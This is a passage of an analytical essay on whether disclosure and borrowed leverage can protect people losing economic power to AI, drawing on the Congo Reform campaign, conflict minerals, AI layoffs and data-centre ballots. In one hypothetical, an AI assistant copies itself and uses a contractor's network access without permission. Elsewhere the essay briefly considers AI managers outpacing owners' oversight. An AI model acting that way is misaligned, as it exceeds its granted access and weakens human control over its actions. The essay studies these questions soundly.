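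Leopold was also unusually vulnerable to outside pressure. He held the Congo because other powers had recognised his claim, and he had broken the promises he had made to get that recognition. He had borrowed from Belgium, which had an option to annex the territory but had passed up earlier chances to use it. With Britain and the United States pressing for change, the Belgian parliament approved annexation in 1908, and Leopold's personal rule ended on 15 November. Britain withheld recognition of the annexation until 1913, when the association judged that conditions had improved enough for it to disband.

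This partial success is about the best result borrowed leverage has produced. Belgium agreed to pay Leopold 50 million francs in gratitude for his efforts. The Congolese had no say in choosing their new ruler, and colonial officials continued to use forced labour in other forms. The market also helped the campaign, because Leopold's system was becoming less valuable as collectors stripped many forests of wild rubber and plantations in Asia began to undercut what remained. The informants took most of the risk. After officials discovered what Shanu had done, they ruined his business, and he killed himself in 1905.

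### Conflict minerals

A century later, American campaigners used disclosure to help people in the same country, by then the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups in the east were making money from mines. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, mainly a banking reform that Congress passed in July 2010, requires companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to say whether their products contain tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold from Congo or its neighbours, and to investigate where the minerals came from. The law does not ban any purchase. Its supporters expected companies to avoid minerals that financed militias, so as not to upset the public, and the militias to run short of money.

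Companies could avoid embarrassment by tracing each shipment back to a mine that no armed group controlled, or by not buying from the region at all. UW–Madison CALS's *Unintended consequences in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* reports that many stopped buying. Seay's *Conflict Minerals, Civilian Livelihoods, and the Unintended Consequences of Western Advocacy* describes a de facto ban on Congolese mineral exports that put between tens of thousands and 2 million miners out of work. The range is so wide because little was known about how many people dug for minerals by hand. These job losses came before the law's provisions were in force. The SEC finished its rule in 2012 and companies first had to report in 2014, so the early harm came from companies preparing for publicity.

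Infants may have been among those harmed. Economists compared the deaths of children born before 2013 in villages near the regulated deposits with those of children elsewhere, before and after the law. They estimated that the law raised the probability of an infant's death by at least 143%, perhaps because families who lost their mining income bought less health care. UW–Madison CALS gives a lower figure, saying that infant mortality around the mines nearly doubled, and attributes this to both the American law and Congo's own policy. The Congolese government banned small-scale mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, which makes it hard for any study of those years to separate the ban's effects from the law's.

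Violence may have risen as well. A militia that controls a profitable mine has some reason to keep order there, since it lives off the miners. When the mine stops being profitable, the militia may move on and rob people instead. The first careful study covered 2011 and 2012 and found that the law had increased violence. *More legislation, more violence* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) uses a larger set of mining sites and follows events to 2015, well after the Congolese ban had ended. It estimates that in a territory with the average number of gold mines, battles became 44% more frequent than before the law, looting 51% and violence against civilians 28%. The disclosure rule made the other three minerals harder for armed groups to sell, which gave them a reason to fight over gold, since a smuggler can carry a large sum of it in a pocket and its origin is hard to trace.

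The law's defenders also have evidence. The Enough Project, an American organisation that had campaigned for the law, interviewed 220 people in 14 mines and towns for *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and Conflict Minerals Reforms on Eastern Congo's Conflict*. It found that armed groups and the Congolese army had left two thirds of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines it surveyed. In the Enough Project's *Progress and Challenges on Conflict Minerals*, Justine Masika Bihamba, who coordinates a Congolese women's organisation, says that armed groups were once in de facto control and that this changed partly because of the law.

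These findings are compatible with those of Stoop and colleagues. Armed groups could have left the tin mines and become more violent around the gold mines, and the Enough Project itself reported that gold still funded them. But its survey has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the mines would have become safer anyway. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, also criticise the academic work, because it either concentrates on the years before 2016 or lacks a proper comparison with the period before the law. The early damage is therefore better established than any long-run effect. However, *Conflict Minerals* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that peace and security had not improved under the rule, and linked the rule to a spread of violence around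 informal gold mines.

This happened even though companies responded to the public. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) found that companies reacted to public attention to the filings as one would expect if they feared for their reputations. Disclosure changed their conduct, and the people applying pressure wished the Congolese well, but many Congolese were probably worse off as a result. Premise 2 therefore overstates the benefits of disclosure. An ally's good intentions help only if the organisation's cheapest way of satisfying the ally also helps the affected group. American consumers could see much more easily whether a company bought from Congo than whether a miner there had work. Requiring companies to report how much they bought from mines free of armed groups would have given them less reason to leave.

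### What investors and customers do with news about AI

The obvious potential allies of employees who lose their jobs to AI are the employer's investors and customers. Both groups have the power to hurt the company, but so far there is little sign that either uses it on the employees' behalf.

On 26 February 2026 Block, the American payments company run by Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs because AI tools let a much smaller team do more. Its shares rose 22% in after-hours trading (Reuters, *Jack Dorsey’s Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands*, 2026) and were still up more than 20% before the market opened the next morning (Kurtenbach, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*, 2026). Block had also raised its profit forecast that day (Bitcoin Magazine, *Block (XYZ) Surges 25% After Slashing Workforce by Over 40%*), so it is unclear how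 much of the rise was a response to the cuts, though the forecast may itself have depended on them.

Other companies have fared worse. Analysts at Goldman Sachs matched layoff announcements in 2025 to earnings reports and share prices. According to Clifford's *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (2025), most of the recent increase in announcements came from companies that gave reassuring reasons, such as automation, and their shares fell by 2% on average. Shares used to rise when companies announced restructuring. CNBC examined 23 large American companies that had announced layoffs because of AI, according to TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026). Shares in 56% of them fell afterwards, and the average fall was 25%.

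The CNBC count is less damning than it sounds. The 56% is 13 of 23 companies, and a fair coin flipped 23 times would come up heads at least 13 times about a third of the time. The newsletter Briefs also lists other pressures on these shares, including tariffs and the Iran war. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026), a paper about social media, says that companies often see their shares rise when they present job cuts as part of an AI strategy, which is hard to reconcile with Goldman's average. The safest reading is that investors have no settled reaction, since they liked Block's announcement but disliked many others.

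Goldman's analysts think investors did not believe the companies' explanations for their layoffs. Debts and interest costs were growing faster, and profits more slowly, at the companies announcing layoffs than at similar firms. The cuts therefore looked like a sign of trouble that managers were blaming on AI, a practice known as "AI washing". Investors who sell for this reason are reacting to financial weakness, and they would presumably welcome the layoffs if AI really did the work. Their disapproval therefore protects employees only until AI can replace them.

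Customers look like better allies. In May 2025 Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had boasted of replacing staff with AI, ended its hiring freeze. Clifford quotes its chief executive explaining that customers should always be able to reach a human. A field experiment published in 2019 by the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues also provides evidence that people dislike dealing with a machine. A financial company telephoned more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer, choosing at random whether a person or a chatbot made the call. The chatbot sold as much as experienced staff when it did not identify itself, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it said at the start that it was a machine.

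That experiment used far cruder software than anything on sale today, so the size of the effect is unlikely to carry over. But it does show that customers can punish automation heavily for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Klarna's customers, though, were acting in their own interest. They wanted a person to answer the phone and didn't mind whether it was the one who had lost the job. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reports that the research firm Forrester expects companies to reverse half of their AI layoffs, but quietly, and by hiring abroad or at lower pay. Customers would then have a person to talk to again, but the original employees would not get their old jobs back.

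Investors can thus reward the same announcement that customers punish. Suppose a company is considering handing its customer service to AI, and the software would cost 3 million more than it saved. If the decision stayed private, the company would keep its staff. But suppose announcing it excites investors, which lets the company raise money more cheaply and saves it 10 million, while annoyed customers cost it 4 million. The company now gains 3 million by going ahead, and publicity has caused the job losses. If investors are instead as suspicious as Goldman found them, and their reaction costs the company 2 million, going ahead would lose it 9 million and the staff would stay. The employees have the same jobs at stake in both cases, and they have no influence over how investors react.

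Companies that expect praise for their AI plans already announce them. Chief executives of large American firms have begun to treat a small workforce as a badge of honour, in the words of a *Fortune* writer whom Clifford quotes. A legal duty to disclose would mostly add reports from companies that would rather stay silent, and it would tend to discourage those companies from replacing workers with AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) observes that firms have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's part in their layoffs, as one would expect if one audience approves of replacing workers and another objects. But a duty could also increase the reward for replacing workers. Investors currently discount what managers tell them about AI, and audited figures would let a company that had replaced half its staff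 prove it.

### A test for borrowed leverage

Anyone who proposes disclosure on behalf of a weak group should first name who can penalize the powerful party, and "the public" is too vague an answer. In the Congo campaign, it was governments whose recognition Leopold needed. For an insurer that uses AI to settle claims, it is mainly the policyholders, who can switch companies, and perhaps a regulator.

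The outcome then depends on how these people use their power. Policyholders want quick and fair payment. If they learn that AI settles 90% of claims and pays in an hour, many will be pleased, and the insurer will be more popular even though its claims handlers have lost their jobs. If the AI wrongly refuses claims, policyholders and claims handlers may end up on the same side, but the insurer can satisfy the policyholders by fixing the software. As with conflict minerals, the effect of disclosure depends on what the organisation does to end the complaints. Firms that had to report layoffs caused by AI could avoid making any by leaving posts empty when people resign. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* reports that firms already rely more on hiring freezes and normal turnover than on dismissals.

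The last part of the test is whether people stay concerned after the news coverage ends. Suppose AI saves a company 4 million a year for ten years, and a boycott costs it 15 million a year. A two-year boycott would cost 30 million, less than the 40 million in savings, so the company could wait it out. A third year would raise the cost to 45 million, so a company that expected the boycott to last that long would give in. Even then, it could start automating again once customers stopped paying attention.

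Customers' dislike of AI may fade quickly. In the telephone experiment, people with more experience of AI minded the disclosure less, and more than a billion people now use AI. Official attention fades too. In April 2017 the SEC's staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the most demanding part of the conflict-minerals rule, which was investigating where their minerals came from. The Congo Reform Association kept going for nine years, which is exceptional. It also asked for a change that would last without it, because once Belgium had annexed the territory, Leopold could not take it back when the meetings stopped.

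### People with nothing to withhold

A defender of disclosure can reply that this is too cynical, because moral concern has protected people who had nothing to offer in return. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and then spent sixty years suppressing other countries' slave trades. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the effort cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year and that about 5,000 people died in it. Enslaved people in the Americas could not vote in British elections or boycott British goods. Revolts such as the one in Jamaica in 1831 did give them some power by making slavery more expensive to maintain, but this can't explain why Britain sent warships to stop Portuguese and Brazilian traders.

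Farm animals are a purer example because they have no leverage at all. The European Union nevertheless banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012, after campaigners showed the public what the cages looked like. People who lose their economic usefulness to AI would start from a better position. They would have relatives, friends and fellow citizens who speak their language, and many people who still had influence could imagine sharing their fate.

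This reply refutes the strong sceptical claim that people without leverage can never gain from publicity. It is less reassuring where the conditions these cases shared are missing. The harm was easy to picture. Photographs of mutilated children filled halls, whereas a gradual fall in the number of decisions that people make has no victim to photograph and often no obvious culprit. The protectors could also limit the protection to what they would tolerate. The European rules still allowed larger, furnished cages, and the price of eggs rose only modestly. Britain's willingness to pay so much for so long is the great exception, and Kaufmann and Pape attribute it partly to domestic politics, because governments needed the votes of religious opponents of slavery in Parliament.

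Every one of these protectors had power of their own, and that condition is the hardest to meet under gradual disempowerment. The people who filled Morel's meetings could influence the Foreign Office because British governments needed votes and taxes, and Leopold had to listen to the Foreign Office because he needed recognition. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that weakens workers, consumers and voters together. A nurse or a teacher can use their leverage to help a dismissed claims handler only as long as somebody still needs the nurse and the teacher. If the only people who keep any leverage are those who own or direct the AI systems, the weak can still appeal to their consciences, but they will be appealing to the people who profit from the conduct.

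## Which kinds of leverage AI removes and which remain

If a hospital could replace a nurse with AI, the nurse would still have a vote, perhaps some savings, and the right to sue if the hospital broke the law. The sceptic's third premise, that delegating to AI reduces what people can withhold, therefore has to be true of every kind of leverage. The table lists nine kinds.

| Leverage | What people can withhold | Who needs it | How AI could change the need |
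|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Work, by quitting or striking | Employers | AI does the work |
| Purchases | Their custom | Sellers | People earn less, and firms sell more to each other and to the rich |
| Taxes | Taxable income | Governments | AI companies supply the revenue |
| Military and police service | Obedience to orders | Governments | Surveillance and weapons require fewer people |
| Protest | Public order | Governments and firms | Authorities find and stop protesters sooner |
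| Votes | Public office | Politicians | Officials follow AI advice that voters cannot assess |
| Local permits | Permission to build | Developers | The need grows, because data centres take land, power and water |
| Property | Money, land and shareholders' consent | Firms that must raise funds | AI firms grow out of their own profits |
| Legal claims | Agreement to drop a case | Anyone a court can order to pay | Nobody can tell who was responsible for an AI system's act |

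### Work

Economists have looked for AI's effect on workers mainly in employment figures. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks a language model could most easily take over. These figures show no sign of mass displacement.

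Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs the exposed group started with, it ended with 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 it would have had if it had kept pace with the other group. The widely reported 19% is this gap between two groups of young workers, not a 19% fall in employment. The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

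The gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Increased dismissals contributed much less. The gap appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff.

Whether AI caused this is unsettled. Iscenko and Millet (2026), replying to an earlier version of the study, called its case for blaming AI flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves report that exposed and unexposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In a summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring now depend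 more on how they set up the analysis. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so higher borrowing costs are unlikely to explain all of it.

Studies from other countries disagree. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This is close to the American pattern. But MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* that a Statistics Canada study published in November found little evidence that AI caused the decline. Head Topics, covering the same study in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), reported that hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure.

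Canada's job market may have a larger problem that hides any effect of AI. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness is concentrated among teenagers, more than 20% of whom were unemployed by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly stack shelves and serve food, which language models do not do. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette), found that employment generally grew through December 2025 whatever the occupation's exposure to AI. The study could not separate the effect of AI from the effects of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting highly exposed jobs, while people in those jobs lost or left them at about the same rate as others. But the Bank dates the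 rise in risk from 2019, so ChatGPT could not have started it.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still make modest use of it. That seems right for now, but firms expect some decline in employment. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years (Genre and Parpais).

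Employment is also an imperfect guide to leverage. An employer who could replace the staff next month can ignore a strike threat today, while everyone still has a job. Pay might show the loss of leverage earlier, since workers whose strike threat is weaker should win smaller raises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has hardly adjusted so far, which is mild evidence that people already in work have kept most of their bargaining power. People who never get hired cannot threaten to strike at all.

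AI can also give some workers more leverage. In the earlier call-centre example, a strike costs a tenth as much if AI answers nine calls in ten. That assumption is reasonable if the remaining staff do the same work as before. But if they are the 20 technicians who keep the AI running, and the whole service stops without them, a strike costs the full 50 million again. Those 20 people then hold the power that hundreds used to share, though they might not use it for their former colleagues.

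### Spending and taxes

Firms need customers, and customers mostly get their money from work. But a firm that replaces its staff keeps all of the savings and loses almost none of its own sales, because its former employees spent most of their wages elsewhere. Every firm can therefore have a reason to automate, even if firms would lose customers if they all did so. Companies that sell food or phones to ordinary households, or advertising aimed at them, would suffer most, so they would have a selfish reason to support policies that keep households solvent. Households' leverage as customers is almost intact, since they still account for most American spending and AI companies themselves sell to the public.

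Governments could preserve people's spending power by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues do not deny that this could work, but they argue that it makes the state responsible for supporting people. Wage earners can bargain with many employers, whereas people who live on a state payment rely on one government, so their safety depends on whether it has a reason to keep supporting them.

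Governments today look after their citizens partly because they need the tax revenue. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of American federal revenue, and a government that let its people become too ill or ignorant to work would soon run short of money. Spending on schools and hospitals therefore partly pays for itself. Few citizens can deliberately withhold taxes, since the state punishes evasion, but its need for productive taxpayers still gives it a reason to protect their welfare and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues expect this incentive to weaken as AI companies supply more of the revenue. The government would then look more like a rentier state, one that lives on income such as oil money, though it would still need to keep the owners of data centres satisfied.

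This is still a forecast. No large government gets most of its revenue from AI, and a government could see the change coming in its own accounts for years. Defenders of redistribution can also object that citizens would not be relying on anyone's kindness, because states collect taxes by force and voters can remove a government that stops sharing the proceeds. That is fair, but citizens would then depend on elections for leverage they now get from earning wages and paying taxes.

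### Soldiers, police and protest

Rulers who want to ignore the public need people willing to enforce their decisions. Soldiers and police officers have families among the people they police, and they can each refuse an order, desert, or miss on purpose. In the Philippines in 1986, Ferdinand Marcos lost power after part of the army rebelled, crowds gathered to protect the rebels, and other soldiers would not attack them.

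Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end governments' dependence on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Software that tracks everyone's movements and messages would let a small staff do the work of a large secret police, and autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. Protest would lose force too, since a government that expects its orders to be obeyed has less to fear from a crowd. Armies and police forces still consist overwhelmingly of people, so this kind of leverage has eroded little. It deserves more attention than its slow erosion suggests, because courts and elections also depend on armed people obeying the law.

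*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback only where it makes disempowerment worse, and hardly consider that people might fight back and slow it down. Textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and English farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. This time many of those displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Whom the public blames for a layoff also matters more than whether AI caused it. Disempowerment is unlikely to proceed uniformly across countries, since the European Union's stronger tradition of employment rights and social security might reduce the harm there.

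American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI. Earlier resistance to machines had mixed results. The British government sent troops against textile workers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on their old scale after farm workers rioted.

The screenwriters could withhold scripts, though, and the machine-breakers faced human soldiers. Skilled people who have already lost their jobs would bring education, contacts and free time to a campaign, but they could not threaten to strike. The paper also predicts that people whose livelihoods depend on AI will form a bloc to defend it, and acknowledges that current protests are too small to stop the technology spreading. Its criticism is best read as a reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable,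 as it doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed.

### Voting after people stop working

Politicians need votes to hold office, and a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet parties court them because they vote in large numbers. This is the most obvious weakness in the idea that people lose political influence when they lose economic value. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have always lived among workers, who expect to grow old themselves and do not want pensions cut.

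In their account, elections continue but have less influence over what governments do. Ministers come to rely on AI to draft laws, run agencies and predict the effects of policy, until they approve proposals that neither they nor the opposition can properly evaluate. AI systems also write more of what voters read. Voters can still replace the government, but the next one receives the same advice and faces the same pressure to keep up with other countries.

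Sahoo (2026) simulates such a process in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In the simulations, people's capacity to contest AI decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal rights to challenge a decision. These figures come from equations that Sahoo chose rather than from observations of any government, so they are weak evidence of when or whether this will happen.

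The main objection is that owners, politicians and consumers would still be people. Suppose AI systems mostly do as their makers intend, do not lie about results, and have no property rights. Shareholders could then tell their companies to do something else, and ministers could replace a system that was producing terrible outcomes. If citizens were going hungry while AI companies piled up wealth, a candidate who promised to feed them should win easily. On this view, the thesis does not plausibly explain why nobody who could stop the process would want to.

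Defenders of the thesis answer that noticing a problem does not give anyone the power to solve it. A chief executive who sees that her company is doing harm to keep up with its rivals can close the department responsible, but the rivals will continue. Most shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing. Harm can also develop gradually, without the famine or scandal that would decide an election.

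The competition argument is weaker within a country than between countries. A national government can bind all domestic competitors, as it does when it sets safety standards, but it cannot bind foreign rivals. Voters can therefore remove the chief executive's difficulty within a country. The objection is also stronger against the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control than against the sceptic. If AI leaves a few hundred owners and officials in charge, people are still in control, but a dismissed claims handler has no more influence than if the machines had taken over.

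### Forty-one votes on data centres

Voters have used their power against the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

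These votes contradict the third premise as the sceptic states it. AI needs buildings to run, and the more work firms give it, the more sites, electricity and water they need. Residents who previously had nothing a technology company wanted can now refuse it a permit. Their power does not depend on having a job or buying the company's products.

The near-sweep does not show that the public would vote this way everywhere, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Residents' power to block a data centre is also limited, because a developer refused in one town can try the next, and a state government can often overrule both. Residents lose most of their leverage once the data centre is built. They also may not want what displaced workers want. Capital B lists electricity bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' concerns, and a developer could address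 all of them with a cleaner, better-sited data centre that replaced just as many claims handlers.

The results alone do not show how much voters knew about particular projects or who had told them. An earlier dispute suggests that information can matter, and that companies do not always volunteer it. In Tucson, Arizona, county officials negotiating over a data centre called Project Blue had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Residents learned in July 2025 that Amazon's cloud business was behind it from the local news site Arizona Luminaria, which had found the name in a county memo. Amid public anger, much of it about water use in a desert city, the city council voted unanimously in August not to annex the site. The developer then pursued a design that used far less water, on land outside Tucson's control.

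Journalists and public hearings raised *p*, the chance of discovery in the earlier model, while the council already had the power to refuse. Disclosure helped because the residents could withhold something the developer wanted. They changed the project, though they did not get everything they wanted.

### Owning part of the AI economy

People who cannot sell their labour might live on what they own. If every household held shares in AI companies, it could collect dividends and vote at shareholders' meetings. But many people own very little. In the United States, the poorer half of households holds about 1% of shares.

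Even people with savings may not be able to invest in the right companies. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, noted that an ordinary American retirement account could not invest directly in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while the sultan of Oman could. A stock-market listing would let savers invest, but it would not help people without savings. Trammell argues that under full automation, a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous than they have ever been.

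The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning capital would protect even people who start with plenty of it. He compares them to landed aristocrats on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics but gradually lost power over the next century or two. Factories and railways became more important than land, and newcomers often built them up using small loans and their own profits. Investors today cannot fully avoid this problem by diversifying, because no fund holds every start-up. Millidge adds that shareholders have limited control over managers, who know and care more about the company. AI managers would be even harder to supervise if they worked faster than their owners could follow.

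Millidge's most striking argument is that existing owners' share of wealth shrinks with each round of growth if newcomers capture any of the new wealth. If newcomers capture just 1% each time, the original owners' share falls to about half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents capture less than half of the new wealth. At exactly half, the original owners would hold 3% after five rounds. Both figures depend on each round creating so much new wealth that the old wealth hardly counts. If total wealth only doubled each round, the original owners would still hold about 24% after five rounds, so their share would fall to 3% in that time only if growth were explosive.

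Whether people as a whole lose their wealth also depends on whether the newcomers are people or AI systems. In the Industrial Revolution they were people. A LessWrong commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that aristocrats were individuals with different interests, and that some became industrialists and did very well. Humans would lose all their wealth only if AI systems could accumulate it for themselves, and Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build such systems instead of obedient ones. If no one builds them, his argument shows only that ownership may pass from some people to others.

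*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that existing powers will become more entrenched when AI can replace labour, which is nearly the opposite of what happened to the aristocrats. Both essays give people who have only their labour to sell little reason to expect that other people's property will protect them. Millidge is more hopeful about politics. He expects human political power to outlast economic power, and thinks welfare states may distribute a large surplus to people who no longer work.

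### Finding someone to sue

A plaintiff can win a lawsuit without being useful to anyone. If an insurer wrongly refuses a retired woman's claim, she can sue, and the insurer must obey a court order to pay even if it could easily do without her business. AI might make this leverage cheaper to use by helping people prepare claims when they cannot afford a lawyer.

AI could also make defendants harder to identify. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant copies itself 17 times and consults AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the systems no longer exist, and none of the rest will accept responsibility. Before a court can hold a person liable, it has to connect the act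 to whoever made, owned or directed the system.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems but owned by identifiable people. It could own property and be sued in its own name, and only acts carrying its secure digital certificate would count as its own. Victims could then sue the company and collect from its assets. The drawback is that AI systems would manage more property, and owners' control would be limited in the same ways that worry Millidge.

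Lawsuits give workers little leverage over an employer that replaces them with AI, mainly because doing so is usually legal. A worker may be able to sue over discrimination, breach of contract or too little notice, but a court will not normally order the company to keep her job.

### Less leverage and none

The loss of leverage so far is uneven. Young Americans seeking work that AI can automate have probably lost some bargaining power, and young French people in similar occupations may have too. Experienced workers do not appear to have lost any, judging by employment and base pay. Governments still need taxpayers and soldiers about as much as before, and residents near proposed data centres have gained leverage. People without savings have little power as owners, but this was already true before AI.

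This is far from the collapse that the sceptical argument requires. A group that has lost its strongest form of leverage can sometimes still win by combining weaker ones. In the call-centre example, the pay cut saves the company 10 million, so a strike that costs it 5 million cannot reverse the cut. But if angry customers cost the company another 3 million, and a city council that sides with the staff costs it 4 million by delaying its new building, the total comes to 12 million and the company gives in. The staff have much less leverage than they once had, but it is enough as long as the customers and the council care about their pay.

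The surviving kinds of leverage depend on each other more than the lost ones did. A strike hurts an employer even if no official approves of it, but a vote, a permit or a court order has force only while officials honor it, and the state can stop any payment it makes. If a government that no longer needed its citizens' work, taxes or military service began to disregard elections and courts, people could lose most of their remaining leverage at about the same time.

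## Whether organisations report their reliance on AI

Most facts about an organisation's use of AI are harder to find out than who was behind Tucson's data centre, because they are in the organisation's own files. A disclosure law therefore has to rely on the organisation to report them, and often on the managers they would embarrass. One assumption of the earlier model was that such a law raises the audience's chance of discovering a practice. New York has tried a simple rule of this kind for layoffs, and it seems to have hardly changed that chance.

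### New York's unticked box

American employers must warn workers and officials before a mass layoff, under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 and similar laws in about a dozen states. New York requires 90 days' notice. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that the state's notice form would include a question about AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) noted that week that employers might be reluctant to admit that AI had contributed to layoffs. Since March 2025 the form has had a checkbox for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers that tick it must name the technology.

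By February 2026 New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none cited AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* In May, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported that no employer had yet ticked the box. Employers had instead cited economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, business sales or relocation. In December, Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, also reported that no notice had cited AI. But she describes the period as the year since the change, which by then was 21 months old, so her figure may date from the spring.

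Other figures suggest that employers often blame AI for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work, publishes a monthly count of job cuts in the United States. Giella reports that the firm attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026. That was 21% of all the cuts it counted, and more than twice the 54,836 that its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives for the whole of 2025.

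### How Challenger gets 142,393

Challenger's researchers collect job-cut announcements from public statements and government filings and sort them by the reason the employer gives, according to HR Dive. They do not investigate whether that reason is true (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). They also count planned cuts, some of which will take years to carry out. For example, Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

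New York's form covers much less, because it applies only to large layoffs in that state. An employer with at least 50 full-time staff must file if it plans to dismiss 250 of them, or 25 who make up a third of the staff at one site, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. Suppose a company announces that AI will let it cut 2,000 jobs across the country, including 40 at a New York office of 200 people. Challenger would add 2,000 to its AI total, but the company would not have to file in New York, because 40 is only a fifth of the office.

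The two counts also come from statements to different audiences. A chief executive announcing cuts is usually talking to investors, who sometimes reward a company for replacing staff with AI. The management scholar Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that a close reading of many of these announcements shows the company saying only that it expects AI to cover the work. A company gains nothing with investors by citing AI on a state form, which a union or a lawyer may read.

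The delivery company UPS shows how a company's explanation for layoffs can change with the audience. In early 2024 its chief executive said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in its history. Fortune (2024) reported that a spokesperson later said AI was not replacing workers. Challenger could include a layoff like this in its AI total because of the first statement, while the company left a box like New York's blank based on the second.

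Challenger's count depends on what employers choose to say, and that changes quickly. In the first half of 2025, employers attributed only 75 job cuts to AI and 20,000 to technology more broadly, HR Dive reports. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that the broader category included some AI layoffs. By the end of the year, the total for AI was 54,836. AI's share of announced cuts then rose from 7% in January 2026 to about 40% in May, according to eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026). Subtracting Challenger's July totals from its November totals gives a share of only 14% for the four months in between. A few very large announcements can change the share a lot, but AI's real effect on jobs is unlikely to have risen and fallen this fast.

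Neither count therefore reliably measures how many people AI has replaced. Challenger's count is probably too high for companies that want to impress investors and too low for companies that keep quiet about replacing workers with AI. New York's count of zero is harder to interpret.

### Why no employer ticked the box

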